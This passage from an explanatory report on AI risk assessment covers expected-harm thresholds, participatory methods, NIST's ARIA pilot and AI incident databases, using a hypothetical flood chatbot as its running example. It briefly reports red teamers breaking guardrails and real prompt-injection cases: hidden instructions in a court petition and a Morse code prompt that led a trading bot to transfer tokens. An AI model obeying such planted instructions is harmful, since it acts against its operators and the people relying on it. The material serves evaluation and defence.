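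Their July 2026 proposal converts such thresholds into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They calculate this with and without AI, then add up the differences across attack types. The chatbot's uplift of 0.12 − 0.04 is also a value with AI minus a value without it.

A multiplier then adjusts the result for how a developer releases the model. It is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers and lower for access limited to approved customers. It can be above 1 if the developer releases the model's parameters, since users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. The simplest version applies the same multiplier to every type of attack, while the full version allows a different one for each.

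For cyberattacks, one analysis uses a baseline of $500 billion in worldwide harm per year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, so a threshold based on reports alone would be far too low. The analysis's other inputs, including the attack volumes, success rates and release multipliers, are its own illustrative assumptions.

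The width of that interval would make such a threshold hard to check. An AI system that increased worldwide cyber harm by 0.2% would add about $1 billion a year, while the baseline's interval is $900 billion wide. The effect would not be visible in the annual totals, so an auditor would have to rely on estimates of its parts. California's law on advanced AI uses damage of more than $1 billion as one criterion for a catastrophic risk. But Anterola and colleagues caution that the law refers to a single incident, while their baseline is an annual total that includes spending on defence.

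The proposal sets no numerical threshold for biological weapons, citing too little evidence. This is a strength, because a weakly supported threshold could make a dangerous release look acceptable. For AI that automates AI research, the proposal suggests monitoring whether progress speeds up instead of estimating harm.

### The case for numbers

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make risk assessments easier to correct. Almost any outcome could fit a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage. But if analysts predict a tenfold increase and the damage stays the same, something in their assessment must be wrong, and they can look for it.

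Regulators can also use numbers to set limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers can work towards that limit, whereas they could disagree about what a rule that such failures should be "very rare" requires.

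Perhaps the most practical benefit is that people can see exactly where they disagree. A police officer and a software engineer may both call the chatbot "fairly risky" for different reasons. Once they write down their estimates, they may find that they agree on the error rate but differ by a factor of fifty on how many drivers would enter the water, so they know what to study next.

### The case that numbers create false precision

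The main objection to numerical estimates is that a number can look more reliable than the evidence behind it. Jackson and colleagues report several concerns about data quality from their workshop. Benchmarks can show that an AI system has an ability, but not how often people will use that ability to cause harm. Incident reports often leave out whether AI played a part. Few specialists understand both AI and the relevant danger, and those who do still need data to base their judgements on.

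Adding detail to a risk model doesn't necessarily improve its estimates. If one uncertain estimate is split into ten, each part needs its own evidence, and the parts may be correlated. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that could be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Most current risk models ignore these correlations, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

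The injury calculation has five inputs, and its correlations could matter a great deal. Suppose that one of the season's two floods is mild and the other severe. In the severe flood, notices arrive later, residents are more desperate for a route and the water is deeper:

| | Mild flood | Severe flood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route questions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of wrong answers | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
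| Share acted on | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chance of injury | 0.0002 | 0.0018 | 0.001 |
| **Expected injuries** | **0.002** | **0.27** | |

The averages are unchanged, but the season's total rises from 0.12 to 0.272 injuries. Nearly all the risk comes from the severe flood, so the city could remove most of it by switching off route answers when the river passes a certain level.

AI risk models are also hard to validate. Analysts can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Validation is difficult even for smaller harms. At 0.12 injuries a season, the city would have about a 30% chance of seeing none in ten seasons, compared with about 67% at 0.04. Ten seasons without an injury would therefore be weak evidence that the chatbot was as safe as the page.

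Jackson and colleagues suggest using several risk models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of a risk's size but rank the possible remedies in the same order, decision-makers can have some confidence in the ranking. This works only if the models are reasonably independent, because models that rely on the same faulty benchmark will agree as a result of sharing its errors.

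Even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues say this is a question for society rather than statistics, and note that the people exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks usually have little say in the decision. A passenger in a car whose driver trusts the chatbot usually has little say either.

The precision the city needs depends on the decision. Sending residents with route questions to the static page would cost almost nothing, and the page is safer in every row of the sensitivity table. The team only has to check that residents can use it and don't act on its errors three times as often. Hiring a second night worker is a harder choice because, if it cost $60,000 a season and removed the whole uplift, the city would pay between $75,000 and $7.5 million for each injury prevented. Before deciding, the city should find out how often drivers who follow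 a wrong answer end up in the water.

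## Learning from affected people and from field tests

Residents know things about floods that the city's four-person team doesn't. A taxi driver may know that people turn round at one underpass because they can see the water from the top of the slope, but drive into another where a bend hides it. That would help the team estimate the chance that a wrong answer injures someone, which is its least certain number. Researchers can collect such knowledge through interviews, workshops and written scenarios. Because people don't always do what they say they would, researchers can also run a field test, a study of what happens when people use a system for ordinary purposes in realistic conditions.

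### From a bus driver's remark to a hazard

An interviewer can take one person through a past flood hour by hour, asking what they checked, whom they phoned and when they left. Interviews suit private matters, such as a shared tablet that could reveal to an abusive partner where a woman is sheltering. In a workshop, people who see different parts of a system can correct one another. A volunteer might say that her shelter always reports its free places, and the person on call might reply that the reports stop at midnight. In scenario writing, participants write a short story about someone who uses the system and comes to harm. They can do this before launch, when nobody has experience of the system to report.

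Engineers can't test people's stories until someone translates them into something observable. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a paper from a 2026 conference, describes one way to do this. Evaluators gather people's concerns and turn each into a construct, a named idea that nobody can observe directly. They then choose behaviour that would reveal it. In the paper's example, a school worries that teachers and students will let a chatbot make their decisions. The evaluators call this "over-reliance" and look at how often a teacher reviews quizzes that the chatbot has written.

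The flood team could treat a bus driver's remark in the same way (the figures are illustrative):

| Step | In the flood chatbot |
|---|---|
| Remark | "Nobody calls it the Station Road underpass. It's the Dip." |
| Construct | Mismatch between residents' place names and official ones |
| Observation | The search finds the closure for 39 of 40 questions with the official name, but for 11 of 40 with "the Dip" |
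| Hazard | The search misses closures when residents use local names |
| Design change | Engineers link local names to road records, and the chatbot asks which road a resident means if it finds no match |

A test writer from outside the city would probably have used the official name throughout and found nothing wrong. The wording of the construct also matters, because the engineers wouldn't have known what to fix if the team had noted only that the chatbot "lacks local knowledge".

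### Whether people find harms that experts miss

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 people from varied backgrounds to imagine future uses of AI and their harms and benefits. They raised harms, such as a loss of trust in institutions, that complemented those on experts' lists. Participants' views on what would happen if nobody built an application also predicted whether they thought someone should build it. The flood team should therefore ask residents both what worries them about the chatbot and what they would do without it.

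*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used crowd workers and a language model to help people imagine how AI could cause harm. The workers and the model were given short scenarios that paired a type of AI failure with a person it might affect, and they described the harm that could follow. This produced 4,113 examples across five applications, and the combined list was more diverse than either the crowd's or the model's alone. Nine responsible AI professionals reviewed the results and found harms they believed they would have missed, but they disagreed on whether to use the tool at the start or as a later check.

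Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built a similar aid, Farsight, for people writing prompts for a new AI application. It shows news reports of related incidents and suggests possible uses of the application, the people it could affect and the harms that could result. In a study with 42 prompt writers, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight, and they rated it more useful than existing resources.

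These results concern how many harms people can think of and how varied those harms are, which is a reasonable measure for the listing stage of an assessment. They don't show how many of the imagined harms would happen. Crowd workers and developers also aren't the people a particular system will affect.

Organisations often have their own staff stand in for the people an AI system will affect. NORC, a US research organisation, makes an AI assistant for people who care for older adults. According to NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026), five employees, including health researchers and non-technical staff, tried to make the assistant fail before real participants used it. This takes few resources and can catch obvious faults without putting a caregiver at risk. But someone who has spent a year looking after a parent with dementia would probably ask questions that none of the five thought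 of.

### HUDERIA, an assessment that starts from rights

In an open conversation about harm, people tend to focus on what they have already experienced. In a rights-based impact assessment, they work through a list of rights, such as the rights to life, privacy and equal treatment, and consider how a system could affect each. HUDERIA is one such method from the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The Alan Turing Institute in London drafted the original proposal, and a committee of the Council adopted the method in November 2024. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the method into four elements, followed by regular review.

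The assessment normally starts with a context-based risk analysis. The team describes the system's purpose, its data and the people it could affect. It then looks for risk factors in where people will use the system, how developers built it and how staff run it. A risk factor is a condition that tends to accompany harm without necessarily causing it, such as having only one person on call for a chatbot at night. Next, the team maps the possible effects on each right and each group. For privacy, it might note that a question to the chatbot about a shelter reveals where someone will sleep.

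The analysis ends with triage. The team can stop there if significant harm is unlikely, or if it rejects the system as incompatible with human rights. To help with that decision, the Council of Europe lists "zero questions" about whether AI suits the problem, including whether existing technology would do better and how much risk AI would add. The city's comparison between the chatbot and the static web page partly answers these questions.

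If the team goes on, it can consult the people affected, which the method divides into five steps:

1. Identify who is most at risk, who is especially vulnerable and who has little say in the design.
2. Reflect on how the team's own backgrounds limit what it notices. Four employees who all drive to work may not think to ask about buses.
3. Decide what the consultation is for.
4. Choose a method that suits the participants' needs and the available time and money.
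5. Carry it out and document it.

In the third element, the risk and impact assessment, the team works out how each harm could happen, then judges its probability and severity. Severity covers the harm's scale (how grave it would be), scope (how many people it would affect and for how long), and reversibility (how fully the victims could return to their earlier situation).

The Council of Europe also recommends considering the proportion of each group that a harm affects, which it calls the group's level of exposure. Suppose a badly translated shelter notice misleads 600 of the 4,000 residents who read only a minority language, while an unclear map misleads 2,000 of the other 196,000 residents. A team that only counted people would fix the map first, even though the notice misleads 15% of the minority-language readers and the map misleads about 1% of the other residents.

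The fourth element is a mitigation plan, in which the team tries first to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, then to restore the victim's situation, and last to compensate the victim. Suppose the chatbot could send a wheelchair user to a shelter with steps. The city could avoid this by checking the building records for step-free access before the chatbot recommends a shelter. If the records are incomplete, the city could reduce the risk by showing a telephone number to call first. If someone still arrives at the steps, the city could drive them to another shelter and pay for any damage to the wheelchair. The plan should also say who is responsible for each measure and how victims can complain.

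Under HUDERIA, teams consider grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many, which avoids some of the problems with risk priority numbers. But HUDERIA has no formula for combining the four variables, so two teams could rate the same harm differently. It is also voluntary guidance, so the organisation that wants to use the AI system can decide whether to consult anyone. A city that expects complaints, for example, has a reason not to.

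The method was still incomplete in 2026. The April edition contains long lists of risk factors and areas of concern, but the detailed questions for consulting people were still to come. For now, a small city that wants to interview residents will need to write its own questions. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026) reports that specialists discussed an online version of the tool in February.

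### NIST's ARIA pilot

Consultation can reveal what people fear or expect. To find out what they do with an AI system, NIST started a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe its pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. All of them used language models, and each took on one or more of these scenarios:

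| Scenario | Task | Serious risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Plan meals that fit someone's diet and preferences | Harmful bias and other risks of personalisation |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel information | Confident false statements |

Every scenario had guardrails, which were rules about what an application may and may not tell the user. An application could break them by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content. Without the second condition, an application could comply with a rule against spoiling plots by refusing to discuss television at all. Similarly, a flood chatbot that answered every question with "check official sources" would never tell residents that a closed road was open, but it wouldn't help them find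 a route either.

NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, it sent them three fixed prompts about television, eight about meals and five about travel. One was a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". In red teaming, people tried to break the guardrails, for example by getting an application to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people chose their own series, diet or trip and chatted until they had what they needed. Red teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires.

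Seven annotators judged 508 dialogues from the pilot and produced 1,582 annotations (NIST, 2025). *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* sets out the procedure (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024). Annotators had to pass a test first. They used reference material to decide whether an application had broken a guardrail, because recognising a spoiler, for example, requires knowing the plot. NIST didn't tell them which level a dialogue came from, though a red teamer's tricks would often reveal it.

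### How the Contextual Robustness Index combines the evidence

NIST summarised the results with the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which it calculates as a tree. Individual judgements are at the bottom, and each higher level summarises the one below. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain the calculation, which drew on the views of 19 field testers and 51 red teamers:

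1. Convert every annotation and questionnaire answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk.
2. Summarise the answers to each question, then combine the questions into one score for annotators and another for testers. This uses means, or medians for the field testers' questionnaires.
3. Average the annotators' and testers' scores at each testing level.
4. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

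One meal-planning application got these scores:

| Testing level | Annotators | Testers | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 6.30 | none | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |
| **Overall** | | | **6.30** |

The field-testing score is (3.56 + 2.03) ÷ 2 = 2.80. Model testing has no testers' score because a single engineer usually ran the prompts.

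The application did worst on the fixed prompts and best with ordinary users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, that the application may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble how people plan meals. They also warn that the high scores came from small samples. NIST could test whether unrealistic prompts explain the gap by running the field testers' own questions through the automated system. If the application still did badly, the choice of prompts would not be the reason.

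Taking the highest level is cautious, because good results with ordinary users can't cancel out a failure under attack. But it also means that a handful of prompts determined this application's overall score, and the experiences of the people who used it had no effect. Taking the mean would have given a score of 4.16.

Averaging the scores of annotators and field testers creates a more serious problem for safety, because the testers' risk score falls when they find the answers accurate, complete and satisfying, even when the answers are wrong. Suppose the flood chatbot tells people that a flooded underpass is open. Annotators who have the closure notice might score the risk at 8, while residents who have no reason to doubt the answer score it at 1. The average is 4.5, even though the residents' confidence makes the answer more dangerous by making them more likely to act on it. For questions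 where users can't recognise an error, the city should report the two scores separately and treat a large gap as a warning.

The questionnaire also asked field testers how likely they were to watch the show, cook the meal or take the trip, but the published scores don't include this item. The city could ask residents whether they would drive the suggested route, to help estimate the share of wrong answers that people act on. Residents would only be reporting what they intend to do, so the team should compare their answers with interviews after a real flood.

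The pilot can't show which application was safest, because the applications did different tasks and the scores have no measure of uncertainty. The scores also cover only validity and reliability, although the design document planned for four kinds of risk. NIST had said beforehand that the pilot would involve far fewer sessions than the first full evaluation. As GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out, ARIA isn't a certification scheme. So far, ARIA is mainly useful as a worked example of how to put scripted tests, attacks and ordinary use side by side.

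### What calibration changed

Annotators can disagree about whether an application broke a guardrail. In ARIA's design, they discuss difficult cases and try to reach a consensus, a process called calibration. NIST published the answers from before and after:

| Did the application violate a guardrail? | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | none listed |
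| Not answered, because of an earlier answer | 223 | none listed |
| **Total** | **964** | **267** |

The number of violations fell by almost three-quarters, but the total number of annotations fell by nearly as much. Violations barely changed as a share of all annotations, from 19% to 18%, but fell from 29% to 18% as a share of the clear yes-or-no answers. Annotators therefore appear to have withdrawn many accusations after discussion if only the clear answers are counted, but almost none if all annotations are.

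The published counts aren't enough to tell which is right. Several annotators reviewed the same dialogue, so part of the drop probably comes from merging their answers into one. The 267 decisions are also too few to cover all 508 dialogues. NIST would need to compare answers about the same dialogues before and after calibration to measure its effect.

The 111 cases of "unable to determine" also deserve attention. If the flood team's annotators can't tell whether an answer about a road was wrong, the official notice may be unclear, in which case residents will have the same difficulty. The team should keep a list of such cases even if later discussion settles them.

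### Why NIST used television plots

In ARIA's design document, Schwartz and colleagues call TV Spoilers a proxy scenario, meaning a stand-in that resembles the real situation. A plot twist and a dangerous recipe are both information that an application should keep from some users. By using plot twists, NIST could let members of the public attack an application repeatedly without exposing anyone to harmful material, and could give every application the same task. NIST has used proxies this way for decades, for example to test software that recognises speakers by voice.

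The design document does not settle how well the scenarios represent the underlying risks, and NIST plans to examine this in each round of evaluation. Test results may not carry over to those risks. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests but may not train them to withhold television spoilers, so an application that leaks spoilers might still protect dangerous information. Conversely, one that withholds spoilers might leak dangerous information, because someone who wants a weapon will try harder than a volunteer who wants to know how *Friends* ends. And a person who gets a poor travel suggestion in a test loses nothing by ignoring it.

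Testing the chatbot on a dry day would have the same limits. Residents could plan a trip to the market while the team marked some roads as closed. The test could show whether they understand the answers, use local names or see when the latest notice was issued, but not what they would do at night with water coming under the door. As a partial check, the city could use the test results to predict how residents will behave in the next minor flood, then compare the prediction with what they do.

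### Two proposals for testing at a larger scale

CIRCLE is named after its six stages, which lead from a concern to long-term monitoring: contextualise, identify, represent, compare, learn and extend. The flood team would gather residents' concerns, design a test, run it, analyse the results, explain them to decision-makers and keep monitoring the system after launch. Each stage produces a document that the next one uses, so a council member could trace a statistic about "the Dip" back to the bus driver's remark.

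The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), at Virginia State University, is a shared testing service in development. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe its online environment, where thousands of remote participants would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report where they got confused, worked around an answer or gave up. Automated scripts would run the same scenarios, and people and a language model would label the results. FRAME would publish indicators such as how much work users had to redo and how well a system served people in different languages.

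| | CIRCLE | FRAME |
|---|---|---|
| What it provides | A procedure that an organisation can follow | Shared participants, software and indicators |
| Who chooses the questions | People in the place where the system will operate | Sponsors, together with FRAME's members |
| Where testing happens | Field sites or a test environment | An online test environment |
| Main advantage | It fits local circumstances | Organisations can share costs and compare results |

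CIRCLE came out of FRAME, and the two are compatible. A group of river cities could pay FRAME to test how people phrase questions about floods, and each city could use CIRCLE to study its own roads and shelters. Pairing scripts with people would help a city find out why its chatbot makes errors. If the chatbot answered 98% of scripted questions correctly but only 90% of the same questions in residents' own words, the city would know that wording caused many of the errors.

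FRAME's claim to measure "real-world" use needs some qualification, because its remote participants work through set tasks. This is closer to ordinary life than a benchmark is, but it is still a test, with the same limits as ARIA's test with television viewers. The evidence for both FRAME and CIRCLE is also limited. CIRCLE uses an imagined classroom as its example and reports no trial. Reva Schwartz is the first author of both papers and of ARIA's design document, so their agreement on what is wrong with benchmarks shouldn't count as three independent opinions.

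### Unrepresentative participants

People with free evenings and an interest in technology are more likely to join a workshop or a test than a night-shift cleaner is. How much this matters depends on what the team wants to learn. To discover a hazard, the team needs only one person who has noticed it, and that person doesn't have to be representative. But a small group can still miss a lot. If a problem affects a share p of the population, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen testers runs into it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 19 testers, as in ARIA's field test, this is 62% for a problem that affects one person in twenty, and 17% for one that affects one in a hundred. The team can improve these odds by recruiting people who are likely to have problems, such as residents with poor eyesight.

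To estimate how common something is, the team needs a representative sample or a correction for an unrepresentative one. CIRCLE, by Schwartz and colleagues, recommends recruiting extra people who don't use AI and giving their answers more weight. Suppose that 60% of the city's residents have never used a chatbot, but only 30 of 150 participants are in that group. In the test, 12 of these 30 (40%) act on a wrong answer, as do 12 of the 120 experienced users (10%). The raw figure is 24 ÷ 150 = 16%. Weighting each group by its share of the city's residents gives 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%, which would raise the estimate of expected injuries from 0.12 to about 0.17 per season.

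Weighting also magnifies the uncertainty from a small group. With only 30 newcomers, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%, so the figure for the whole city could be between 19% and 39%. Weighting can't correct for groups that are missing altogether. If the team tested no deaf residents, it has to recruit some.

### Cost

Studies with people are slower and more expensive than automated tests. CIRCLE acknowledges this and notes that many teams couldn't sustain such work alone, but argues that the studies produce evidence more relevant to decisions about using a system. This is plausible, though some studies may still not be worth the time and money.

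The city can judge a study by the decision it might change. Suppose that twenty interviews with drivers and a one-day test with forty residents cost $10,000, a sixth of what a second night worker would cost for one season. Whether that worker is worth hiring depends largely on what drivers do when they reach the water. A study that settled this could pay for itself within a season, unlike even a well-designed study of whether residents like the chatbot's name.

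HUDERIA's triage applies the same idea to whole systems, letting teams skip the later elements when the risk is low. But a team that has consulted nobody may wrongly conclude that the risk is low, and then skip the consultation that could have corrected the mistake. A few interviews with people outside the team before triage would take little effort and help guard against this.

### Disagreement over what counts as harm

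Annotators, residents and officials may disagree on whether an answer did any harm. Some of these disagreements are factual. If two annotators disagree on whether the chatbot called a closed road open, they can check the notice and the time of the answer. Calibration works well for such cases.

Other disagreements come from different needs or values, and a vote would hide them. Imagine the chatbot tells everyone in a low-lying street to "leave now". Nine of ten workshop participants find this clear and helpful. The tenth can't leave without an ambulance and says the message would frighten her without telling her what to do. If the majority decided the score, the answer would be rated harmless. ARIA's procedure is better here because annotators' separate judgements stay on record when they can't reach a consensus.

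A record of disagreement doesn't settle what a city should do, and critics can fairly object that engineers need a decision. Rights can narrow the choice. If people with disabilities are entitled to equal protection in an emergency, a disabled participant's objection to unequal protection stands however many people outvote her. But rights can conflict. A register of residents who need an ambulance would help the city rescue them, but burglars could also use it to find people who are less able to resist.

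For this message, the city doesn't have to choose between the participants, because the chatbot can say "leave now, or call this number if you can't leave without help". The team would probably not have thought to include the phone number if it had kept only the average score.

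## Tracking recorded misuse and irresponsible use

Field testers use a system because someone asked them to, so researchers collect recorded cases to learn what people do with it on their own initiative. These cases are the main evidence for what Goldstein and Sastry call observed use. For the flood chatbot, the public reports that staff deleted during past floods already provide a few such cases.

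### Building a record

To turn those deletions into a usable record, the team would:

1. Collect deleted reports, complaints, police notes and local news stories, and merge entries about the same event.
2. Write a rule for what counts as an incident.
3. Code each incident by actor, method, target and harm.
4. Have two people code the same incidents separately, and measure how often they agree.
5. Count the incidents, and publish the rule next to the totals.

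The counting rule can change the totals more than anything residents do. The team might count a report only if it was false when the resident sent it and the chatbot repeated it to someone. That rule would exclude a lie that staff deleted before anyone asked about the road, although a record of near misses would include it. It would also exclude an honest report of "underpass clear" sent twenty minutes before the water arrived.

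The coding sheet for one false report might look like this (illustrative):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | A resident, identity unknown |
| Intent | Unclear |
| Method | False statement through the public web form |
| Target | Drivers heading for the underpass |
| Harm | None known; three people received the answer |
| Part played by AI | The chatbot repeated the report as fact |

Coders need to be able to write "unclear". If they have to call every report deliberate or honest, their guesses will look like findings in the totals.

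Simple agreement between coders can also mislead when one label is rare. Suppose two coders each label 10 of 100 reports as deliberate, and they agree on 86 of the 100. Two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

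A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two coders in this example each called ten reports deliberate, but they had only three of those reports in common. For ordered scales such as severity, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

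### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms and near harms from AI. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains it and reviews every submitted report. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026. The largest groups were scams and impersonation (27), political influence (25), errors in legal and other formal records (19), and vehicles, robots and other physical systems (18).

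Many of these recorded incidents are not misuse. In one, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a waterway. Anyone studying misuse has to filter out such accidents first.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to read the database's reports and label each incident's cause, type of risk, severity and risk level under the EU's AI Act. Based on these labels, the MIT AI Risk Initiative classes about half of reported incidents as intentional and 5% as uses that the AI Act would prohibit. The most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. The share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

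MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell over the same years. The number of such failures could still have risen. For example, if failures go from 40 of 100 incidents to 60 of 200, their share drops from 40% to 30% while their number rises by half.

The labels are uncertain. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately coded ten incidents. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.56 for the AI Act's risk levels and 0.31 for severity. The researchers then compared labels from eight language models with those the reviewers had settled on after discussion. Four models agreed with the reviewers on the AI Act's risk levels less than chance would predict.

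After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two human reviewers on all five sets of labels. But Opus 4.6 had proposed the clarifications after reading the models' reasoning about the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. Matching the reviewers is also a weak test for severity, because they agreed so little on it. The researchers plan a larger study with a separate set of incidents for checking. Until then, the tracker is safer to use for broad patterns, such as the growth of fraud, than for the exact share of incidents at a given severity.

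### What developers can see

Journalists rarely see private chatbot conversations, but the company that runs the chatbot can. Several developers publish threat reports describing accounts that misused their models and how the company responded. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company finds such accounts using automated classifiers that flag possible violations and a threat intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse.

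Some companies' allegations also appear in the public databases. Atherton includes Google's claim that a group called Outsider Enterprise used Gemini to build phishing sites for text-message scams.

Totals from developers need careful reading. Around the 2024 elections, Anthropic reported about 100 election-related enforcement actions in a year, including warnings and some bans for repeat violators. This figure counts the company's responses, so a more sensitive classifier would have raised it even if users had behaved the same way.

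Threat reports also leave out ordinary use. A developer can study it by analysing conversations in bulk, without having staff read them one by one. Anthropic's Clio, from 2024, is an early tool for this. In this kind of analysis, a language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size.

The city could use the same approach to count how many residents ask the flood chatbot about tap water, which it wasn't designed to answer questions about. If the city reported only topics that at least 25 residents had raised, nobody could pick out the woman who asked about a shelter on her partner's tablet. But the burglar wouldn't show up either, because he is one person. Bulk analysis is therefore better at finding common irresponsible use than rare, serious misuse, which the city would still need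 individual investigations to find.

### Google DeepMind's baseline

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early record of how people misuse AI that produces text, images, audio or video. The team, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, searched for cases using a monitoring tool that covers millions of social media pages, blogs and news sites, and their own keyword search. After removing duplicates and irrelevant results, they had 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024. They excluded accidents in which no identifiable person misused the system.

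Two of the researchers reviewed each report separately, then discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. They coded the tactic and, where the report allowed, the goal:

| Goal | Tactics recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping public opinion | 66 | 26.5% |
| Making money from products or services | 51 | 20.5% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% |
| Research and testing | 37 | 14.9% |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% |
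| All others | 34 | 13.7% |
| **Total** | **249** | |

Marchal and colleagues describe the first row as 27% of all reported cases, but the percentages are shares of the 249 recorded tactics. A campaign that both impersonated a politician and ran fake accounts would count twice. Of the 191 cases, the share that aimed to shape opinion could therefore be higher or lower than 27%.

Nearly nine in ten cases exploited what the AI system could already do, and most needed little technical skill. Impersonation was the most common tactic. In one case, criminals used AI to pose as a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and got the worker to transfer $25 million. Most attacks on AI systems themselves were demonstrations by researchers. Marchal and colleagues found only two such attacks outside research, one of which involved a tool that artists use to stop AI developers from training on their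 work.

They also found uses that broke no rule but still troubled them. For example, consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff used AI to write favourable news stories, which then appeared on her campaign website. A record limited to breaches of a company's terms of service could miss such cases.

### What later records add

*Emerging threats in AI* (2026), a review by researchers at Zayed University, the Dubai Police and Liverpool John Moores University, draws on 95 sources and sorts misuse into nine domains. It doesn't include a new count of cases, so it can't show whether the pattern from 2024 has changed.

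The review also uses "misuse" much more broadly than the DeepMind study. Its domains include biased decisions, energy consumption and crashes of self-driving cars, most of which involve no intent to harm. That breadth makes it useful for finding kinds of harm that a team has overlooked. Its details need checking, because it describes two US bodies, NIST and the National Transportation Safety Board, as British, and cites the same 2019 article for a fraud of more than $25 million and for one of $243,000.

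The 2026 additions to the AI Incident Database show more about how misuse is changing. In the DeepMind data, every recorded prompt injection came from research, but by May 2026 someone had reportedly hidden instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. That month, a user of the social network X reportedly used a Morse code prompt to get a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. Atherton also lists a ransomware operator, reported in July, that relied on a language model to attack a company's database.

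These cases suggest that attacks on AI systems now happen outside the laboratory. A handful of well-supported cases is enough to establish that, but not to show how common the attacks are. For the flood team, the cases make a hidden instruction in a public report a more realistic threat than the 2024 study alone suggested.

### A test for irresponsible use

The tracker separates intentional from unintentional harm, but "unintentional" covers both a driver misled by a slow refresh and a volunteer who never phoned the shelters on her poster. Four questions help to tell an accident from irresponsible use:

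1. What had someone validated the system to do?
2. What did the deployer, meaning the person or organisation that put it to use, know about its limits?
3. Which checks did the deployer skip?
4. Who bore the harm?

The last question helps answer the third. Someone who risks only their own time can reasonably check less than someone whose mistake would affect people who had no say.

The healthcare algorithm from the first section, which used past spending as a stand-in for illness, shows how the test works in practice. Accurate cost predictions would not have validated it for choosing patients, because it could predict costs well and still be a poor guide to who needed care. The bias harmed Black patients, and according to *Emerging threats in AI*, correcting it in the sample would have raised their share of the patients flagged for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

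The other two questions are harder. The review doesn't establish what the hospitals knew before researchers published the problem in 2019. The hospitals apparently didn't compare the health of patients with equal scores, which is how the researchers found the bias. Whether the situation called for that check is debatable, since the developers had worried about bias and still missed it, though the check looks obvious now. This evidence doesn't show that the hospitals acted irresponsibly before 2019. A hospital that kept using the uncorrected algorithm after reading the study would have acted irresponsibly, because it would have known about the flaw and how to check for it. The developer promised to address the bias, and hospitals began auditing other predictive tools.

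Atherton's list includes 19 errors in formal records, many of which are easier to judge. Courts sanctioned several lawyers whose filings contained citations that AI had apparently invented. Lawyers have to check that the cases they cite exist, whatever tool produced the citations, so it matters less what these lawyers knew about language models.

### Why incident counts are not rates

The number of incidents in a database is the product of several things, only one of which is how often people misuse AI:

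Recorded incidents = uses × share that are misuse × chance that someone notices × chance that someone reports it × chance that the database includes it

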